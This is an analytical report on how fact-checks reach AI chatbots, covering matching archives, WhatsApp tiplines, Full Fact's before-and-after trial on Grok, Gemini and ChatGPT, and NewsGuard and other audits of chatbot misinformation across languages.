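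Suppose a web page contains a long chatbot answer about gout. Its first 100 characters might be "Gout is a painful form of arthritis. It flares up when uric acid forms crystals in a joint. Rest and". All of this is accurate. If the answer recommends onion water three paragraphs later, the first search doesn't include that claim. It might still return the fact-check on onion water, but only because both texts mention gout, and it would do the same for an answer that never mentions onions. The second search is more likely to find the fact-check because of the claim itself, but if it compares the text as a whole, one false sentence may have little effect on the result.

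The assistant's published evaluation measures use and satisfaction rather than matching. In a questionnaire at a fact-checking conference, 72 people rated the assistant 3.56 out of 5 overall. It received 18,106 requests in 2025. It could not extract the page for 31% of user requests, sometimes because the address was wrong.

The archive's future is less certain than the assistant's. The EU project ended in September 2025, and Ontotext planned to keep a public version of the archive, with selected content, as a demonstration for customers.

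### Tiplines and alerts for fact-checkers

Meedan's software gives fact-checks directly to the public through WhatsApp tiplines. It replies at once if it finds a close match and otherwise puts the message in a queue for fact-checkers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tackling misinformation one algorithm at a time*. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* shows a demonstration in which the software immediately answers a question about alkaline foods and COVID-19.

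A tipline avoids several problems of screening chatbot answers. Its users have asked for a check, so their messages should match a debunked claim much more often than ordinary chatbot answers do. If a message that rebuts a false claim is matched to that claim, the match does no harm, because the tipline replies with an article instead of blocking the message. When the search finds nothing, a person may take over.

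Meedan reports that its matching model beat models from Google and Facebook on its own benchmark. That benchmark mostly paired messages in the same language, and Meedan says only that it has seen good performance in practice when matching across languages. The most useful independent figure comes from Magomere and colleagues, whose strong embedding model ranked the right fact-check first for 55% of Meedan's tipline messages. They tested the search rather than Meedan's working system, which can return nothing when no match is close enough.

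Full Fact uses matching to find politicians and newspapers that repeat a claim it has recently checked. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025), the first version of the matching system compared vectors and often confused different people or places. The team added software that recognises names and parts of speech, and trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of a match. Full Fact says the result is far more accurate but gives no figure. A screening tool would probably benefit from the same additions.

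Full Fact also defines a match more strictly than most research does. In *Searching News Media for Repeated Claims*, Corney (2022) counts two claims as a match only if they have the same truth conditions, meaning that the same facts would make both true. This rule is better for a screen because it excludes contradictory claims. Full Fact's supporters labelled thousands of possible pairs to train the system, and Corney states that this improved its precision, but again gives no figure.

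More than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, which process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. A chatbot giving a million 30-sentence answers a day would produce about 90 times as many. Fact-checkers review what the tools find before acting on it. Full Fact uses language models to judge whether two claims mean the same thing, but never to judge whether a claim is true.

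Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* reports survey results on time saved. Before using the tools, only one organisation surveyed said that media monitoring typically took less than an hour a day. Afterwards, eight said they could extract claims in under an hour. This is useful evidence that the software helps people find claims, but it does not show how accurately the software matches them.

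### NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims

NewsGuard sells the product closest to a ready-made archive for chatbots. Its analysts write a report on each false claim, recording where it began and how harmful it may be, and collect examples, typical phrases, search terms and web addresses. NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process* says that analysts keep watching for variations and add them to the entry. These additions could help a search find reworded claims, though the original evidence may not refute every variation.

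NewsGuard offers its catalogue under licence for use in AI models and lists technology companies among its customers, without naming them. Its *False Claim Fingerprints* page states that 73% of the time, the company flags high-risk claims before any public report or fact-check. If that is right, the catalogue would shorten the delay before a screen can catch a new rumour. The page does not explain how NewsGuard calculated the figure, which covers only claims the company noticed and so does not measure what share of all false claims the catalogue includes.

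The size of the catalogue is also unclear. NewsGuard says it includes 64,000 examples of false claims, while the page about the data feed gives a figure of more than 42,000 instances of claims spreading. Both numbers may include many sightings of the same claim, but a screen's coverage depends on the number of different claims.

In June 2026, NewsGuard launched a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which uses the catalogue to prepare answers. According to NewsGuard, the chatbot cites the debunk instead of repeating the claim, and uses only sources that the company considers reliable from a list of more than 12,000 sites. *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*, Stelter's CNN report on the launch, describes a demonstration in which the chatbot debunked a piece of medical misinformation. A company's own example is weak evidence. NewsGuard regularly audits other companies' chatbots, but gives no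 measured result in its description of this one.

Even a good result would not show that the catalogue was responsible, because restricting the chatbot's sources might alone keep out most false claims. A useful test would compare the chatbot with and without the catalogue, using claims listed in it, claims missing from it, and accurate statements on the same subjects.

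## Chatbot answers before and after a fact-check is published

Public chatbots that search the web can find a new debunk without a screening system, so asking them the same question before and after a fact-check appears gives a rough idea of its effect. Full Fact did this in 2026, and most of the wrong answers it recorded before publication were gone afterwards. But it did not track similar claims that nobody had fact-checked, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from its articles.

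### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking language models about claims it was about to debunk. Reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask, and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Google's Gemini just before they published the article and again afterwards.

In the first five months they found 39 major errors. Their list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after it, but one entry often covers several models. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after:

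| Model | Wrong before | Still wrong after | New error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **6** | **1** |

If the reporters repeated every question and listed every error they found, 54 of the 60 wrong answers no longer appeared. Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so these counts do not give error rates.

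At least 27 of the 33 early entries concern images or video, such as AI-generated pictures and old footage with a false caption. This limits what the trial can show about screening text. If a user links to a fake photograph and the chatbot replies that it is genuine, the reply alone contains no claim that a search could match to a fact-check. A screen would also need the user's question, and probably the picture. Only a few errors involved only text. For example, Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

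### A correction, a persistent error and a new one

One fake picture showed a cabin window that a passenger had nearly gone through on a Ryanair flight. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said at first that the picture was real, then answered correctly after Full Fact published its fact-check. Full Fact does not say whether those later answers cited its article. Grok and one Gemini model cited its fact-checks when they debunked a fake picture of burning ambulances and a made-up confrontation in the House of Commons. These citations are the most direct evidence in the trial that a fact-check changed an answer.

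An AI-generated picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, fooled Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After a fact-check was published, Grok and another Gemini model used it to explain that such images were not real, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted the picture. The fact-check was on the open web by then, so a gap in coverage does not explain their answers. The trial does not show whether the two models failed to search, did not find the article, or found it but did not use it.

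The third case began with a false rumour that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly said there was no ban, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused the UK of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check appeared, Grok dropped the quotation but wrongly claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. A screen would probably miss this new error, as it would most claims that a model invents.

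Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar mistake when asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. It correctly said there were no such reports, but then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. In both cases, the model answered the question correctly but added a false detail that the question hadn't asked about.

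### Other explanations and the companies' replies

Some wrong answers would probably have changed without a fact-check. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 40% of the time, at random. If researchers keep only the cases where its first answer was wrong, 60% of the second answers will be right even if nothing has happened in between. Full Fact could have measured this by asking twice about claims it didn't fact-check.

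Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since at least three of the five models were wrong the first time on eight of the entries. Other news coverage is harder to rule out, because newspapers and other fact-checkers may have corrected the same stories in the same days. The companies may also have updated their models.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its application programming interface (API), a connection meant for software, rather than testing ChatGPT as consumers use it. It also said the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image or video files. This matters because the trial consisted mostly of pictures, and a model that can't open a link has to answer without the post's content.

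Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tested it. But Google ran this test after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the test does not show how the website would have answered before publication. The two older Gemini models gave 21 of the 28 wrong Gemini answers, but the other seven came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact describes as part of Google's most recent generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro also persisted in two errors. X did not comment on Grok's errors.

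Full Fact used the API because it could not tell which model versions people were using in apps or online, so the trial is better evidence of how these models respond to a new fact-check than of how often the public gets wrong answers.

### False stories with and without a fact-check

Morgan Wack and other researchers come closer to having a comparison group in *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*. They collected 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 made-up stories from eight known influence operations. The models rejected the story in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true.

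The models rejected a story 93% of the time when at least one fact-checker certified by the International Fact-Checking Network had debunked it, and 76% of the time otherwise. The overall rate was 81%, which implies that about three in ten of the stories had a certified fact-check.

The fact-checks may not account for the whole 17-point difference. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which newspapers are also more likely to cover, so the models may have had more good sources of every kind. But the models' answers also used the specific vocabulary of corrections published early enough to be in their training data, an exploratory finding that suggests the models learned from the corrections themselves. A correction that works only through training reaches users when a company releases a newly trained model, which may be long after the rumour has peaked.

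The models rarely repeated the stories, so most of the gain must have come from turning vague answers into clear rejections. Supplying the model with the fact-check therefore has an advantage over a screen that looks for assertions of a debunked claim, which would not flag a vague answer.

Fact-checks reach chatbots faster through web search, and assistants with search switched on usually find some fact-checking site. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) reworded 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, so that assistants would be less likely to find the fact-checkers' articles by wording alone. They put each claim to four assistants through their ordinary websites, sometimes as a user checking the claim and sometimes as one who believed it.

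| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations citing a fact-checking site | 89.2% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 63.0% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

The first row is encouraging, but it counts any cited fact-checking site, whether or not the article was about the claim. About one GPT conversation in seven also cited a disinformation site, so the answer still depended on which source the model relied on.

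Chatbots can pick up new fact-checks quickly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok named Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, when people on X asked about images from the war in Iran. The number rose from three on 27 February, the day before the war began, to 147 the next day and 214 the day after. By 8 April, Grok had named Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, so its findings were reaching users who could not read Persian. ASL19 publishes Factnameh's work and has an interest in showing its reach. The count also covers only replies that named Factnameh, so it leaves out cases where Grok missed a relevant fact-check.

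### Chatbots compared with search engines

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published a test it had run with NewsGuard. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

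The chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Nearly a fifth of the answers fell in between. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot identified the false premise.

The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure if its relevant links offered only false information. This standard is lenient because a page with one good link among several bad ones would pass, even though a hurried reader might not click the good one. The chatbots' advantage may therefore be larger than the difference between the two percentages.

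The AI summaries that some search engines place above their links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half, and most of them failed. Web search evidently doesn't guarantee a good answer from a chatbot, because the result also depends on how the system selects and reads its sources.

Google replied that many of the answers NPR marked as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare". Microsoft said that its AI answers draw on search results and that users should check the sources. The digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield viewed the chatbots more favourably, partly because they can bring up debunks written in other languages.

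### Why NewsGuard's audits don't form a trend

A year before the NPR test, NewsGuard had reported a much worse result. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated a false claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% in August 2024, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Set beside the 7% from NPR's test, this looks like a dramatic improvement, but the tests differ in almost every respect:

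| | NewsGuard, August 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 6 |
| False claims | 10 | 30 |
| Subjects | politics, health, international affairs, companies | Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives |
| Age of the claims | spreading that month | up to about eight months |
| What counts as a failure | repeating the false claim | not challenging the narrative |

The wording of the prompts also matters. NewsGuard uses a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malign actor" prompt written as if by a user who wants to produce misinformation. NPR also put its questions to search engines, so it probably did not ask for false articles. A chatbot may be good at refusing to write propaganda but poor at answering questions about it correctly, or the reverse.

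Fact-checkers have also had more time to debunk older claims. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, an audit repeated weeks later will probably give different results, partly because the models begin to cite new debunks and reliable reporting. That fits what Full Fact observed, though NewsGuard gives no figures for it.

Even NewsGuard's comparison of 2024 and 2025 is less negative than its headline. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts, and a year later they answered all of them. The share of prompts that got neither a false claim nor a refusal rose from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges this in its press release, reporting that the combined rate of false claims and refusals fell from 49% to 35%. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share of false claims rose from 26% to 35%, so their answers became somewhat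 less reliable, but the rate did not double.

The monthly results also vary too much for two of them to establish a trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, a month before the 35% result. The combined rate of false claims and refusals fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. Such swings are to be expected with only ten claims, since one claim that every chatbot repeated on every prompt would add ten percentage points.

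Results for individual chatbots rest on even fewer answers. Desmarais's *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* reports August 2025 rates ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Each chatbot received three prompts on each of ten claims, so these rates correspond to 3 and 17 answers out of 30. The gap between the best and the worst is probably real, but the order of those in the middle means little. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, none of the ten companies answered NewsGuard's request for comment.

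NewsGuard takes the test claims for its chatbot audits from the catalogue of false claims that it sells. Every test claim therefore already has an entry with a debunk, and a screen using the catalogue would cover them all. The audits measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods that such a screen could in principle catch. They leave out myths missing from the catalogue and claims that a chatbot invents. They also do not measure how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions, few of which are about a current hoax.

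NewsGuard has a commercial reason to show that chatbots need its data. In a test of its own safeguards, it found that leading chatbots repeated 20% of the false narratives, while a model using those safeguards repeated none. That result would be unsurprising if the narratives were already in NewsGuard's catalogue.

### Differences between languages

Audits that compare languages usually find that chatbots do worse in some than in others, though English is not always the best. NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages and counted both false claims and refusals as failures. In July 2026, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, compared Mandarin with English on ten pro-China falsehoods. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025),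 from the research organisation ISD, instead counted how often four chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources when asked about the war in Ukraine.

| Audit | Answers per language | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January 2025 | about 300 | failures: Russian 55%, Chinese 51%, Spanish 48%, English and German 43%, Italian 39%, French 34% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 60 | Russian state-linked sources: 12 of 60 in Spanish and Italian, 9 of 60 in German and French |
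| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 220 | false claims: Mandarin 33%, English 24% |

The January 2025 figures do not show how much of the difference came from refusals. A chatbot that declined to discuss the news in Russian would score as badly as one that repeated propaganda, but screening against debunked claims could flag only the propaganda.

Lin and Blachez report false claims separately and leave out the malign prompts, so their result is easier to interpret, but it rests on only ten claims. Eight of the eleven chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Meta AI's rate was 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers out of 20. The versions tested include Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were old by July 2026.

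Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language. In English, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it said millions had signed, and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, and no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones.

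The subject made more difference than the language. Across both languages, the chatbots repeated 35% of the falsehoods about Taiwan and 20% of those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media cover Taiwan's local news too thinly to compete with Chinese state media. Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025) describes the same problem in other NewsGuard tests. Chatbots answered well about the massacre in Bucha, which the press had covered in many languages, but several repeated an obscure story about the death of a nonexistent Danish pilot.

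Perplexity and Mistral told NewsGuard that reliability can vary between languages. Mistral said it blocks untrustworthy websites and works with public institutions to improve its coverage. Inflection cited its guardrails and its warning that Pi may make mistakes, and Meta said it was reviewing the answers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, You.com and DeepSeek did not reply.

Local coverage may also explain the opposite result. Desmarais cites a report in the French newspaper Les Echos that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. If French media had debunked these claims more thoroughly, a question in French would have been more likely to lead to a debunk.

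Maristany de las Casas found little difference between the five languages tested, but all five are widely spoken Western European languages. The slant of the question mattered more. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to malicious ones. The audit measured citations, and an answer can cite a state outlet without repeating a falsehood.

Another test, by the organisation Policy Genome, is too small to give useful rates. Samokhodskyi, the organisation's founder, asked six models seven questions about Russian disinformation and found that the answers varied by language. The clearest example was Alice, the Russian company Yandex's chatbot, which refused to answer the questions in English, according to Euronews (2026).

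Few audits cover languages with little published text, where chatbots may not find any source at all. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked AI search products the same three mental health questions in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers cited none. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language, so the decline is not inevitable. The questions were not about false claims, but a chatbot that consults no sources can't find a new debunk in any language.

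The language gap has causes other than sources. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages and measured how well each model separated true from false using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. English scored 0.046 higher than the other languages on average, and 0.116 and 0.130 higher on the two smallest models. Since the claims were identical, the gap must come from how the models handle each language. Roughly half of the gap was present in the models' internal representations, and the rest arose when the models turned these into a verdict.

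None of these audits repeated its questions after a new debunk appeared. Grok's use of Factnameh shows that a fact-check in one language can reach people who use other languages within days, but nobody has measured how often that happens or how long it usually takes.
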